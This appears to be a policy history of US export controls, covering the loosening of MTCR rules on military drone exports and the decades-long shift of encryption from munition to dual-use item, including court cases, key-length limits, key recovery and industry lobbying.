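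The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020), which represents businesses of all kinds, welcomed the decision the day it was announced. Its post, by the head of its defense and aerospace council, repeated much of the White House statement almost word for word. The post is good evidence that organized business supported the change and that its message matched the government's, but weak evidence that the Chamber had shaped the policy, since an association can endorse a decision that others obtained.

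Officials openly gave commercial reasons of their own. Peter Navarro, the President's assistant for trade and manufacturing, spoke alongside Tina Kaidanow, a senior State Department official, at the *Briefing on Updated Conventional Arms Transfer Policy* (Kaidanow and Navarro, 2018). In 2020 the White House said that the existing standards hurt American industry. In 2025 the State Department promised "opening new markets for the U.S. UAS industry" (UAS stands for unmanned aerial systems), as quoted in Defense Daily's *State Department Will Review UAS Export Requests As It Does Manned Fighters*. An administration that already saw drone exports as trade policy may not have needed much lobbying to loosen the rules.

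The companies' complaint about Chinese competition can still be compared with what they received:

- **Large military drones:** The 2020 decision ended the presumption of denial for slower models. The 2025 policy also let manufacturers sell through the Foreign Military Sales program more easily, according to Stone and Catchpole. In that program the US government itself sells the equipment to the foreign government, generally without an ITAR license.
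- **Small commercial drones:** Relief came only in 2026, when BIS dropped the license requirement for many sales.
- **The home market:** On the day of the August 2026 export rule, the President announced a 100 percent tariff on imported drones heavier than 25 kg and those with thermal cameras, and 25 percent on most lighter ones. Arnold & Porter says that some allied products pay less.

The industry did not get a change to the MTCR itself, so manufacturers in other member countries still depend on how their own governments interpret the presumption of denial. That may suit American companies, since a US exception gives them an advantage over European competitors that a shared amendment would not.

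### Allied objections and the risk of imitation

Several close allies had asked Washington not to act alone in 2020. Shephard Media's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy* reported that the decision "went against explicit requests", and Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center described "great and widespread opposition" among them. Stohl is a critic of looser drone exports, so her account is not neutral, but it is consistent with the failure to reach consensus at Auckland.

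The regime cannot punish a government that approves a sale, so it depends on members restraining themselves in similar ways. Under its "no undercut" policy, a member that refuses an export expects the others to refuse the same item, so that no member loses business by being careful. A member that decides on its own which aircraft deserve the strictest treatment makes that arrangement harder to sustain.

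Any other MTCR member could claim the same discretion. Russia, which is a member, could announce that some class of missile no longer deserved a presumption of denial because armies commonly used it with conventional warheads. Van Diepen worries about this kind of precedent. The United States would also find it harder to object after exempting a class of its own products without consensus.

US officials replied that the decision was consistent with the guidelines, which allow Category I exports. This is correct for any single sale but less convincing for a whole class of aircraft, because the guidelines provide for approvals only on "rare occasions". BIS described the change as a "systematic framework" for applying the presumption, but the framework's purpose was to stop applying it to most large drones.

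They also pointed to the remaining safeguards. The United States requires periodic consultations with buyers about how they use Category I drones, and officials can check that a buyer uses the aircraft as agreed. These measures address misuse by buyers of American drones, but they would not restrain a Russian or Turkish exporter that copied the reinterpretation without the monitoring.

The US government welcomed the prospect of other countries following its example, saying in a statement that Janes reported that it "looks forward to all MTCR nations joining us in adopting this new standard". If every member adopted the 800 km/h limit and nothing more, the result would resemble the amendment that the United States had failed to get, but the danger is that each would choose a different exception.

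### The case for going further

Karako thinks the reforms have been too cautious. They are "too little, too late", in the CSIS essay's words, because the allies who most need long-range weapons still face slow reviews. Karako also suggests that the rules should depend on who receives the weapon rather than how fast it flies, since a fast missile in Japan might do more to deter China than a slow drone would.

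Besides presuming approval for exports to close allies, Karako suggests helping them build missiles, such as Tomahawks or hypersonic weapons in Japan and Australia. Both Trump administrations and the Biden administration kept the ban on exporting production facilities.

The proposal rests partly on the argument that allies unable to defend themselves with conventional missiles may start to consider nuclear weapons. Karako cites former Japanese prime minister Shinzo Abe's suggestion in 2022 that Japan might discuss sharing American nuclear weapons. This is a plausible reason to arm some allies, but Abe's remark followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine and does not show that supplying missiles would have made such a discussion unnecessary. Providing missile factories is also harder to reverse than selling drones if an ally's government or policies change.

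The executive branch could make most of these changes alone, as it did for drones. Karako also points to a bill in Congress that would end the presumption of denial for NATO members, major non-NATO allies, and the other Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand). The MTCR's list would remain a guide to what Washington should keep from hostile countries, but whether an aircraft could carry 500 kg for 300 km would no longer matter for exports to allies.

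## Classification by original user: encryption as a munition

Encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, went on the US Munitions List because of who used it, whereas the missile rules covered aircraft based on what they could do. According to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000), US officials treated all cryptography as munitions, whatever its purpose, because nearly all buyers of cipher machines after the Second World War were armies, diplomats and intelligence services. Diffie and Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker with an interest in looser controls, but their account of this early period is not in dispute.

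### The text of Category XIII(b)

By the 1990s encryption was in Category XIII, "Auxiliary Military Equipment", along with diving gear and camouflage paint. The version the State Department printed in the Federal Register (1993) covered cryptographic equipment and software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information or information systems".

The encryption entry reached much further than the entries around it. The paragraph just before it covered cameras only if they were designed or modified for military purposes, and the entry for body armor had a similar condition. An encryption product only had to be able to keep information secret, so a program for encrypting a dentist's patient files was a defense article unless an exception applied.

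The nine exceptions included password protection, pay-television receivers, antivirus software, and cash machines and other equipment restricted to banking. They also included authentication codes, which show that nobody has altered a message but leave it readable. Most of the exceptions allowed products that could not hide what people wrote to each other. Banking equipment was the main departure from this pattern.

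### How civilian users arrived

Banks could use encryption of any strength for money transactions. Officials had accepted that the financial system needed good protection, and banks were then the main civilian customers for encryption, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress had requested. The exception worked while payments traveled between bank machines, but the study noted that ordinary messages would contain financial details too once shops, manufacturers and their customers all did business over networks.

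In 1977 the government adopted a cipher for civilian use, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), developed at IBM. It became mandatory for sensitive but unclassified government information. Meanwhile, academics were inventing public-key cryptography, which lets two people agree on a secret key over a line that others can overhear.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to restrain this research. One of its employees unofficially warned an engineers' society that a conference talk on public-key work could violate export law. The National Research Council reports that the speakers' university consulted its lawyers and the talk went ahead. The NSA also hoped that an academic committee would recommend legal limits on publishing, but the committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency, which left export control as the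 government's remaining power.

Personal computers then made encryption an ordinary software feature. A cipher program works the same way for an army as for a bank, and a disk containing one looks like any other disk. Reason's *Code Words* (1992) reported that the NSA had used the old rules to block nearly all exports of products with cryptography, including antivirus software, which the 1993 text exempted.

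Officials looked for another way to separate military from civilian products and settled on the strength of the encryption. Diffie and Landau compare this to classifying guns by caliber, which works because hunters do not need artillery. But a bank moving a billion dollars needs encryption as strong as that used for a top-secret message.

### Getting a product off the list

A company could apply to the State Department for a munitions license, which normally named the product and the customer. This suited a firm selling radios to a foreign army, but a software publisher selling through shops and resellers often did not know who the final customer would be.

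The better route was a commodity jurisdiction request, the procedure for settling which department controls a product. If the State Department transferred the product to Commerce, the government reviewed it once and the company could then sell it much more freely.

According to the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (1996), the State Department made the formal decision but never approved a transfer without NSA's agreement. Schneier was a critic of the system, but the National Research Council also describes companies negotiating with NSA before they applied. NSA and the company had usually agreed on what the company would change by the time a formal application arrived, so the decision took only a few weeks. NSA counted only those weeks as the time approval took, while companies included the months of discussion beforehand.

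The agency would not promise approval for a product that did not yet exist, and its reasons for a refusal could be classified. Even when a request succeeded, usually only the object code came off the Munitions List. The source code, which programmers can read and modify, stayed on it. Products with no encryption also stayed on the list if they had a "socket" where users could insert their own, although the regulations did not mention such products.

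### The 1992 arrangement

The Software Publishers Association, a trade group, wanted a fixed rule to replace this bargaining. In June 1992 someone reported on pem-dev, a mailing list about email security, that the association's talks with NSA had fallen through at about the time they became public. But on July 17 the association reached an agreement with the Bush administration. The association told reporters that sales of encryption software could exceed $5 billion a year within five years, an estimate that helped its case.

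Accounts differ on who made the deal. Garfinkel, in *NSA allows encryption*, describes an agreement between the association and NSA. Diffie and Landau describe one between NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a maker of cryptographic software. The association may have negotiated for the whole industry, but the rule covered only two ciphers, RC2 and RC4, which were both RSA's trade secrets. Any publisher that wanted to use the rule had to buy a license from RSA.

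The National Research Council lists the main conditions for mass-market software:

- **Cipher:** The product had to use RC2 or RC4 with a 40-bit key, and could not run the same data through both.
- **Tampering:** Neither the user nor another program could be able to change the encryption or lengthen the key.
- **Key exchange:** If the product used public-key cryptography to agree on the 40-bit key, the public key could be no longer than 512 bits.

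The State Department then sent the company test data and a random key. If the product encrypted the data correctly, it automatically moved to Commerce's list. The detailed conditions appeared in a department newsletter, not in the regulations, so officials could change them without inviting public comment.

The National Research Council could find no analytical basis for choosing 40 bits and thought the number was probably a political compromise. Many people outside government assumed that NSA could easily break any encryption it allowed to be exported. Diffie and Landau doubt that the limit pleased either side. Encryption with 40-bit keys was too weak to protect a company's product plans, but it could still hinder mass surveillance, because an interception system has only a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. If even a few percent of the world's messages had weak encryption,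 the system would have trouble sorting them. NSA therefore had reason to care how many people used encryption as well as how strong it was, and a limit on key length addressed only the strength.

### Key length as a control parameter

A key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1, so a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values. If a cipher has no other weakness, an attacker must try the keys one by one, which is called a brute-force search. Each extra bit doubles the work:

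- 40 bits give 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion keys.
- 56 bits, the length used in DES, give 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion. This is 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many as 40 bits.
- 128 bits give 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

The time needed to try every key is 2ⁿ divided by the number of keys the attacker can test per second. On average, the attacker finds the right key halfway through.

In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French institute INRIA, broke a message that Netscape's web browser had encrypted with 40-bit RC4. He used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, and it took eight days. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did the same in eight days with a single $83,000 graphics computer, which tested about 830,000 keys per second.

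In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, demonstrated a machine built to search for DES keys. It cost less than $250,000, tested about 90 billion keys per second and found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The table gives the time to try every key at these speeds and at a round trillion keys per second, ignoring differences between ciphers.

| Keys tested per second | 40 bits | 56 bits | 128 bits |
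|---|---|---|---|
| 830,000 (student's computer, 1996) | 15 days | 2,750 years | 1.3 × 10²⁵ years |
| 90 billion (EFF machine, 1998) | 12 seconds | 9 days | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |
| 1 trillion (illustration) | 1 second | 20 hours | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ years |

A key of fixed length gets weaker because the speed in this calculation keeps rising. If the speed an attacker can afford doubles every 18 months, the key loses the equivalent of one bit in that time. After *t* years, an *n*-bit key takes only as long to find as a key of *n* − *t*/1.5 bits would have taken at the start. The 40-bit limit stayed in place for more than four years after the 1992 agreement. On this assumption, a search had become about eight times faster by the end of 1996, and officials would have had to raise the limit by one bit every 18 months to keep the protection constant.

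The EFF machine came two and a half years after the student's computer and cost roughly three times as much, but it was about 100,000 times faster. A doubling of speed every 18 months would explain a threefold gain. Most of the rest came from chips designed only to test DES keys. A regulator who sets a key length therefore has to guess both how fast ordinary computers will improve and whether anyone will build special-purpose hardware.

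The same arithmetic shows why no compromise key length lasted. None of these machines could feasibly break a 128-bit key by brute force, and a 128-bit cipher takes about as much computation to run as a weaker one, so customers had little reason to accept a shorter key.

### Munition or speech

The rules also depended on distinguishing a weapon from a description of one. Source code is a set of instructions for a computer, but programmers also read it to learn how a method works and publish it to explain their ideas. Three Americans asked the courts whether the government could require a license before they shared source code.

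In February 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether it controlled the export of the first edition of Schneier's textbook, *Applied Cryptography*, which prints the source code for several ciphers. Less than three weeks later the department answered that it did not. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same code, and in May the department classified the disk as a defense article under Category XIII(b)(1).

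The department's licensing director, William Robinson (1994), argued in the letter that the disk was not an exact copy of the book. Each program was in its own file, ready to compile, which he called "an added value" to anyone building encryption into a product. The programs included a version of Enigma, the German cipher of the Second World War. Karn replied that the code was already public. The department held that its public-domain exemption applied to technical data, which did not include cryptographic software.

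After losing two appeals inside the department, Karn sued. Judge Charles Richey (1996), in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, ruled for the government on every claim:

- Congress had barred courts from reviewing the designation of defense articles, and this included the decision that a particular disk matched the list.
- The control did not violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Richey assumed for the sake of argument that the code was protected, but found that the rule was not aimed at its content and met the test for laws that restrict speech only incidentally.
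- Treating the disk differently from the book did not violate the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process.

An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 because the regulations had changed while the appeal was pending.

Others used the exception for books. Philip Zimmermann had written PGP, a free email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed, and a federal grand jury investigated. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan. The government did not challenge the book, and prosecutors later dropped the case without giving a reason.

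When the government moved most encryption to the Commerce Control List at the end of 1996, it kept the distinction between printed and electronic source code. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) required licenses for electronic source code and left printed code uncontrolled, though it reserved the right to control print that a machine could scan. The Bureau based the license requirement on the software's "functional capacity" to encrypt, not on any ideas the code might convey. This reasonably describes what worried officials, but scanning removes most of the practical difference between the two forms.

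Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle. In August 1992 the State Department told him that the software was a defense article. Bernstein sued, and in 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code is speech.

In August 1997, after the transfer to Commerce, Judge Patel held that the new rules were also an unconstitutional prior restraint, partly because they singled out encryption from other software. A prior restraint is a requirement to get government permission before speaking. Patel ordered the government not to enforce the rules against Bernstein or people using or publishing the program, but suspended the order two weeks later while the government appealed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

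On May 6, 1999, a divided three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld Patel's decision. The majority reasoned that source code is a form of speech, according to FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999). It found that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion and had too few safeguards, such as prompt decisions and court review. It also held that a court could not separate the controls on source code from those on other encryption products, so the ruling threatened those controls too, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999).

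The appeal ruling never took effect. On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel, and Chief Judge Hug withdrew the opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government then loosened its rules, and in April 2000 the court returned the case to Judge Patel without a rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. People still cite *Bernstein* for the principle that code is speech, but the withdrawn ruling does not bind any court.

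Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, taught a course on computers and the law. According to EFF's summary, he argued that the deemed-export rule restricted teaching about cryptography whenever a foreign student was in the room. On July 2, 1998, Judge James Gwin rejected his First Amendment challenge, treating encryption code as mainly functional. Venable (1998), the law firm representing Karn, noted that Gwin expressly disagreed with Patel.

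The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio and three other states, reversed that decision in April 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it added that courts could consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons for controlling it. The government had changed the export rules by then, so the court sent the case back to Gwin without deciding whether they were constitutional.

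*Junger* is thus the appeal ruling from these cases that still stands. It settles less than Bernstein's supporters had hoped, because the government may still be able to license the export of code even though code can be speech. The same question has come up again with AI model weights.

### The lasting cost of export versions

The rules did not limit encryption sold inside the United States, but they still weakened it. About half the sales of American information technology companies were abroad, and supporting two versions of a product was expensive. Netscape sold a strong version of its browser in shops and offered a 40-bit version online, where foreigners could download it. Most Americans used the 40-bit version too because it was easier to get. The National Research Council concluded that the controls had weakened the encryption in many products sold domestically.

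The council agreed with supporters that the controls had slowed the spread of cryptography worldwide, since few foreign companies sold general-purpose software with encryption built in. But it could not say how much of the delay came from the controls, because most people in the United States did not use encryption either.

Some of the harm from these controls appeared much later. When a browser opens a secure connection, it and the website's server first agree on which ciphers to use. In the 1990s engineers added "export" options to this negotiation so that American products could communicate with foreign ones. In January 2000 the United States largely stopped using key length to decide what companies could export, but many servers kept offering the old options. Two attacks published in 2015 exploited the 512-bit limit on key exchange.

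Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), in *A Messy State of the Union*, described the attack known as FREAK. An attacker who controls part of the network between the user and the website proceeds as follows:

1. The browser asks for strong encryption, and the attacker changes the request to ask for the export version.
2. The server sends back a 512-bit public key.
3. The browser should reject a key that it did not ask for, but because of a programming error it accepts it.
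4. The attacker factors the key, which means finding the two prime numbers that its maker multiplied together to create it, and can then read the connection.

Factoring a 512-bit number is much easier than searching 2⁵¹² keys, so public keys have to be far longer than the keys of ordinary ciphers. By 2015, factoring one took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. Many servers also used the same export key for long periods, so an attacker could factor it once and keep using the result. When researchers announced the flaw in March 2015, their scans showed that 36.7 percent of servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export keys. A user was at risk only if the browser also had the flaw, but Apple, Google and Microsoft had all shipped software that did.

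The second attack, Logjam, exploited a weakness in the design of the negotiation, so it needed no error in the browser. It affected Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing on a key, in which the server supplies a large prime number. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues found in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015) that 8.4 percent of the million most popular websites with secure connections still supported the 512-bit export version. Of the vulnerable servers, 82 percent used the same prime. After a week of calculations for that prime, the researchers could break each new connection using it in about a minute.

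Programmers' mistakes in checking keys also contributed to these failures, as did website operators who left obsolete options switched on for 15 years. But the weak options existed because the government had required them. When BIS changes a drone's permitted flight time, the old limit does no further harm, but the 512-bit limit had been built into software around the world, and short keys remained usable until browser makers began refusing them in 2015.

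## Transfer between lists: encryption as a dual-use item from 1996

President Clinton ordered most encryption off the Munitions List on November 15, 1996, and a Commerce Department rule moved it to the Commerce Control List on December 30. Products designed or adapted for military use stayed on the Munitions List. Mass-market software was still easiest to export with keys of 40 bits or fewer, but a company could now export 56-bit encryption if it promised to work on products that let the government recover the text of messages.

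### A new list with most of the old restrictions

Clinton's *Memorandum on Encryption Export Policy* (1996) justified the transfer by citing the spread of civilian encryption and the economic importance of the market. It also asserted that the Commerce Department could control these exports without harming national security. *Encryption*, a chapter of the Bureau of Export Administration's 1999 report on export controls, suggested that the change of label alone might help sellers, because foreign civilian customers might prefer products that Washington did not class as munitions.

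Ordinary dual-use treatment would have immediately freed much encryption software from control. President Clinton's Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), prevented this by attaching special conditions to encryption products removed from the Munitions List. The Commerce Department then created a separate reason for control for these products, "EI" (encryption items).

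| Situation | Ordinary dual-use software | Encryption under EI controls, December 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| The author publishes it online | Outside the EAR | Still under the EAR |
| A foreign product contains a little of it | Outside the EAR | Under the EAR, however small the US share |
| Foreign firms sell something comparable | Officials might have to issue licenses or lift the control | Officials could take this into account but did not have to |
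| Shops sell it to the general public | License exception, no review | License exception only after a government review |

Posting an encryption program on a website that foreigners could access counted as exporting it, unless the owner took precautions against foreign downloads. Americans also needed a license to help foreigners develop or manufacture encryption abroad. The order gave the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, a vote on the committees that settled disputed license applications. This gave law enforcement a formal say in a system that intelligence agencies had dominated.

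The Bureau of Export Administration said the transfer "maintains a continuity of controls". Clinton's memorandum allowed encryption to go back on the Munitions List if Congress passed a new export law that did not let Commerce keep adequate controls.

One result was that a product's controls depended on when it was transferred. Unlike products moved in the general transfer, programs that the State Department had released individually to Commerce before November 15, 1996, were not subject to EI controls and kept the lighter terms of ordinary software.

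### Key recovery as the price of 56 bits

In a key recovery system, someone other than the user holds a spare key. Much the same idea was earlier called key escrow. The Clinton administration wanted "key recovery agents" to keep these keys and give them to police or other officials with legal authority to request them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. Vice President Al Gore said in July 1996 that looser export controls depended on industry accepting key recovery, as American Banker's *Banks May Benefit from Call for Stronger Encryption* reported.

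The December rule turned this into a scale of rewards:

- **40-bit mass-market software** could leave EI controls after a single review, which might take only seven days.
- **Products with key recovery** could use a new license exception, KMI (for "key management infrastructure"), whatever their key length. The exporter first had to name a recovery agent whom the Bureau found satisfactory.
- **56-bit products without key recovery** could use the same exception until the end of 1998, but only if the company submitted a plan for developing or marketing recoverable products. It had to renew its eligibility every six months, and renewal depended on meeting the plan's milestones.
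- **Everything else** needed a license for every country except Canada.

The administration was using export rules to influence what Americans used at home. No law limited domestic encryption, and a bill to require spare keys would have met fierce opposition. But another Congressional Research Service report, *Encryption Technology*, explained that most companies did not want to make two versions of a product. If key recovery was the condition for selling abroad, manufacturers might build it into all their products.

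The condition damaged the products it was meant to promote. In September 1998 a working group of the President's Export Council, a body that advises the government on trade, reported that foreign governments and security firms were telling customers that all American encryption had a back door. The claim was false for most products, but official policy made it easy to believe. Companies were also promising years of development work in return for permission to sell 56-bit encryption, which became less useful to them after the Electronic Frontier Foundation showed in July 1998 that a small organization could break it.

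Two months later Gore announced that exporters of 56-bit products would no longer need a key recovery plan. The change took effect on December 31, 1998, as the two-year offer expired.

### From the length of the key to the identity of the customer

Commerce had already begun making exceptions for particular customers. In May 1997 it allowed banks to give home-banking software with keys of any length to customers worldwide. In September 1998 it extended a license exception to financial institutions in 45 countries, and by the end of the year it had eased restrictions on exporting strong encryption for health data and companies' internal information. These exceptions followed the reasoning behind the old exemption for bank machines but covered much more of the economy.

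Licensing was still a large operation. In the 1998 fiscal year the Bureau received 1,753 applications for encryption exports. It approved 1,575 of them, worth about $2 billion, and denied 13. The low number of denials is weak evidence of how strict the controls were, because companies had reason not to apply if they expected officials to refuse.

The United States was meanwhile asking its allies to tighten their rules. According to Koops's *Crypto Law Survey* (2005), COCOM, the Cold War export control group that preceded Wassenaar, had lifted its controls on mass-market encryption software in 1991, but the United States kept separate rules. Wassenaar's General Software Note similarly let members export mass-market software with keys of any length, which the United States regarded as a loophole.

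In December 1998 Wassenaar members agreed that this note would no longer apply to encryption. A new Cryptography Note exempted mass-market products, now including hardware, but only those with encryption of 64 bits or less. This tightened controls on strong mass-market software, at least for members that had been using the old note. Members also dropped controls on all encryption of 56 bits or less and on some consumer goods, such as DVD players.

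The tightening did not last long in the United States. On September 16, 1999, the White House announced that it would stop limiting most exports by key length and rely instead on a technical review before sale, reports after export, and a license requirement for many sales to foreign governments. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), published on January 14, put the policy into effect.

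Under the January rule, a company could export encryption of any strength to foreign individuals and businesses once the Bureau had reviewed the product. If the Bureau had not objected within 30 days of receiving a complete request, the company could start selling. Exports to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria remained prohibited.

Exporters could also sell "retail" products to government customers. Officials judged whether a product was retail by how many copies it sold and through what channels, whether customers could modify it, and how much help they needed from the seller. A web browser qualified easily, while a high-end network router did not. These criteria concerned a product's market more than its technical power. They are harder to apply than a test of key length, but they do not go out of date every time computers get faster.

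The Bureau was most lenient with source code. Anyone could publish encryption code online without a review, as long as they emailed the Bureau a copy or the web address by the time of publication. The Bureau presented this partly as a response to "open source" development, in which programmers publish their code and improve one another's work. It also specified that posting code where anyone might download it did not count as knowingly exporting it to a forbidden country. These rules reversed the 1996 policy on internet posting, at least for published source code.

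By 2001 the government had largely stopped deciding on individual sales of encryption products, but it was still examining the products. License applications fell to 1,094 in fiscal year 2000 and 341 in 2001, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002). Licenses approved in 2001 were worth $31.1 million, less than 2 percent of the 1998 figure. Companies still submitted 983 requests for technical review that year, covering 1,553 items, and officials classed nearly 80 percent of the products they reviewed as retail.

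Later changes reduced the paperwork. In October 2000, a second Bureau of Export Administration rule titled *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) removed the 30-day wait for exports to the European Union and eight other countries, and ended the distinction between government and other customers there. In 2002, a U.S. rule first extended mass-market treatment to keys longer than 64 bits.

In 2010 the Bureau's successor, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), stopped requiring a review of each less sensitive product (*Encryption Export Controls*, 2010). Instead, a company could register once, classify its own products and send an annual list. BIS compared this to a bulk license for everything the company made. The 2010 rule also adopted a Wassenaar note excluding many products that use encryption only incidentally. BIS has since dropped the registration step but kept the annual list.

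### What is still controlled

Encryption hardware in entry 5A002 and the related software in 5D002 still need a license for export to every country except Canada, according to *Encryption items* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The regulation still includes the 1996 argument that the government controls encryption software for what it does, not for any ideas it conveys. In practice, most exports qualify for License Exception ENC, and BIS tells exporters that the exception has no ["unexportable" level of encryption](#).

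The table follows the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, last updated in February 2025. "Partner countries" are those on a BIS list of mostly close allies.

| Product | What the exporter must do |
|---|---|
| Mass-market phone app | Classify it as 5D992 and include it in an annual report; no license for most countries |
| Published source code, standard ciphers | Nothing; it is outside the EAR |
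| Published source code, non-standard cipher | Email BIS and a reviewer at Fort Meade |
| Encryption chip or code library for other manufacturers | Submit it to BIS; outside partner countries, wait 30 days |
| High-capacity network equipment | Submit it to BIS; get a license for the more sensitive government customers outside partner countries |
| Product customized for a government | Submit it to BIS; get a license for government customers outside partner countries |
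| Product with an open socket for the user's own encryption | Submit it to BIS; get a license for any customer outside partner countries |
| Tool for breaking encryption | Submit it to BIS; get a license for government customers, even in most partner countries |

Exporters cannot use License Exception ENC for embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. Encryption designed for military or intelligence use is still on the Munitions List.

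According to U.S. government guidance, an app falls entirely outside the EAR once its developer has completed the mass-market steps and made it freely available.

The strictest rows resemble the system of the early 1990s. Officials then objected to products with a "socket" because they could not know what encryption a customer would add, and they still cannot know this. But they no longer refuse sales to ordinary customers because a product can keep messages secret.

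### The campaign

The software and computer industries worked through several organizations. The Software Publishers Association had negotiated the 40-bit arrangement in 1992. The Business Software Alliance represented large publishers such as Microsoft. The Computer Systems Policy Project spoke for 13 large technology companies, including IBM and AT&T. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition formed in 1998, united companies and their associations with other opponents of the controls.

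Another computer industry association, CCIA, joined the coalition. Its general counsel, John Scheibel, said it did so because controls without international agreement would not work and the country would be "exporting jobs rather than encryption technology".

Civil liberties groups wanted much the same change because they feared that key recovery would give the government access to private messages, while companies mainly feared losing customers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation supported Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit and built the machine that broke 56-bit encryption. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) publicized evidence against the policy. Free-market groups also opposed the controls. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that they were futile because people abroad could already download the source code for most popular strong ciphers for free.

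In Congress, their main bill was the Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) Act. Five House committees reported the version introduced in 1997, but the national security and intelligence committees did so only after amending it to preserve strong controls. Neither chamber voted on any encryption export bill in that Congress.

Supporters tried again in 1999. A Senate alternative, the PROTECT Act, would have immediately lifted export controls on encryption with keys of up to 64 bits and allowed 128-bit exports to a broad range of users, its sponsor told a U.S. Senate hearing. It would also have let American companies export strong encryption whenever foreign products of the same strength were generally available. Both bills got through committee, but the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records no further action on either.

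Industry also had ways to reach officials directly. Forty-five commenters responded to the 1996 rule, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Export licensing*. From 1997, exporters, privacy groups and police advised on encryption together through a subcommittee of the President's Export Council. The Bureau later named Americans for Computer Privacy and the Computer Systems Policy Project among the groups it had consulted. It credited companies with helping it fit the reporting rules to the way they did business.

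### Counting foreign products

If foreigners could buy strong encryption elsewhere, American controls would reduce American companies' sales without protecting secrets. The security company Trusted Information Systems began counting encryption products in 1993 to test whether they could. By December 1997 it had found 656 foreign products from 29 countries, compared with 963 American ones.

Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, updated the count. They posted a call for information to newsgroups and mailing lists, checked trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web. They found 805 foreign products from 35 countries, an increase of 149 in 18 months. Britain had 139 and Germany 104. At least 167 of the products used ciphers stronger than 56-bit DES.

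Americans for Computer Privacy paid for part of this work, and two of the researchers came from Network Associates, which sold encryption software. The products were real, and the appendix lists them, so anyone could check the total. The total is harder to interpret, because it counts a best-selling program and an obscure one equally, and about four-fifths of the products were not among the 167 with stronger ciphers. Some products may also have been missing, since the team worked quickly and relied on what companies advertised.

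Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average. Three years earlier, the National Research Council had examined some weaknesses in foreign products. One British program, for example, recommended a single master key for a whole organization, so anyone who got the key could read everything. But the council did not think American products were necessarily more secure.

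A 1995 study by Commerce and the NSA found that American companies still dominated the software market and that all the major producing countries controlled encryption exports to some extent. In 1999 the Bureau cited the study to argue that claims of widespread foreign availability were inaccurate. Critics had apparently used the same study to argue the opposite. *Endnotes For The Computer Revolution, Encryption & True Threats to National Security*, the notes to an essay on the Electronic Frontier Foundation's website, cites a Commerce survey as confirmation that foreign encryption was widely available.

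Both readings had some basis. American companies led the market, but the study also found that customers could not judge a product's actual strength. They sometimes chose a foreign product with an impressive label over an American one that looked weaker, so even badly made foreign encryption could take sales from American companies.

The best example was Brokat, a German banking software company. German banks could not get strong encryption in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, so Brokat supplied it. By 1998, according to the President's Export Council working group, Brokat had half the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue. Brokat had used the gap in American products to enter a much larger business, which a count of encryption products would not show.

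### Forecasts of lost sales

A study by the Computer Systems Policy Project forecast that American companies could lose up to $60 billion in computer system sales in 2000, or 30 percent of the $200 billion expected, according to the newspaper item *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion* (1996). The forecast counted sales of whole computer systems, so it depended on customers rejecting an entire system because its encryption was weak. Brokat's success suggests that some would have, but 30 percent was an upper limit, and the affected companies had sponsored the study.

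In April 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, published estimates of what the White House's encryption strategy would cost. The low estimate was $35 billion over five years (Gillogly, 1998, *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B*). The high estimate was $96 billion, or $140 billion with a key escrow system (McCullagh, 1998, *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*). Erik Olbeter, the main author, described the work as the first systematic calculation from outside the technology industry.

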